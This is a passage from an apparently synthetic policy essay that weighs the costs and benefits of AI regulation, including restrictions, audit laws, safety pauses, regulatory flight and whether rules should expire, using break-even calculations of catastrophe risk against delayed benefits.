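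Even so, a legislature can add his concern to the break-even calculation. With the original numbers, the restriction prevents a catastrophe in 8 of every 10,000 cases. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people, the restriction saves about 6.6 million lives on average. About 170,000 people die each day, so this equals 39 days of deaths. If AI would soon have ended all death, a restriction that delayed it by more than 39 days would cause more deaths than it prevented. If AI would have prevented only one death in ten, the break-even delay would be a little over a year, still shorter than the fifteen-month wait.

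The result is very different if the risk is higher. At a hazard of 1 per cent a month, the chance of catastrophe over fifteen months is 14 per cent, and the restriction saves more than 900 million lives on average, nearly as many as die in fifteen years at the current rate. The objection is therefore strong only if the danger is much smaller than the AI Futures Project fears.

Deaths during a delay are permanent, but the survivors can still use the technology afterwards. The permanent loss from a delay grows with its length, whereas extinction would end the benefits of AI along with everything else. A delay that never ended would come closer to extinction, because those benefits would also be lost permanently.

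Less drastic rules may delay innovation too. Gans (2024) warns that even the prospect of regulation could slow the adoption of AI. He cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability. But liability can expose a company to damages far larger than the cost of a report or an audit. The current state laws, which don't require permission to release a model, give developers little reason to delay one.

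### Rules that don't work and rules that never end

A rule can also fail to prevent any harm. The New Zealand Ministry for Regulation's *Artificial intelligence*, a review of the economic literature, concludes that AI harms are so new, and may be so hard to reverse, that fixed rules made in advance are ineffective. It recommends adaptive approaches such as staged deployment and sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

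The assumption that the audit law removes 30 per cent of the hazard is not based on any measurement. Publishing a framework prevents harm only if it leads a company to take more care or shows the government that it needs to act. But if the catastrophe would cost one year's world output, and the other assumptions are unchanged, the law would justify its $1 billion cost by removing just 0.6 per cent of the hazard. Under the same assumptions, the restriction would not be worth $500 billion even if it removed the hazard completely.

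The effect of a pause is just as uncertain, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent and costs customers 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. Gan doesn't convert the risk into money, but his figures imply that the delay is worthwhile if a catastrophe would cost more than about a fifth of the value of those services. A pause therefore looks well worthwhile, but only to someone who accepts the 75 per cent estimate and believes that the research would work.

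A rule can even increase the danger. Winter and Bullock warn that overly strict regulation could drive AI development to countries with less oversight, and Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. In either case, e would be negative and no loss would be large enough to justify the rule. A company is unlikely to leave a major market to avoid compliance costs of less than 1 per cent of its investment in a model, but it has a much stronger reason to leave if a restriction stops it from training the model.

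The other danger is that a legislature never repeals a rule that has proved unnecessary. If repeal is certain and would recover 95 per cent of the audit law's cost, the threshold is about $310 billion. It rises to about $1.7 trillion if there is an even chance of repeal, and to $3 trillion if there is no chance. Even $3 trillion is only 2.5 per cent of one year's world output.

The case for the restriction could depend on whether it is permanent. Suppose its $500 billion cost is spread evenly over the fifteen months. If the legislature never lifted it, the total cost at a 4 per cent discount rate would be almost $10 trillion, and the threshold would rise to about $11,000 trillion. That is more than the loss if everyone alive died, valued at $1 million per person. A legislature that adopts such a restriction should therefore give it an expiry date, so that keeping it requires a new vote. But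 a divided legislature might then let the restriction lapse even after learning that the danger is real.
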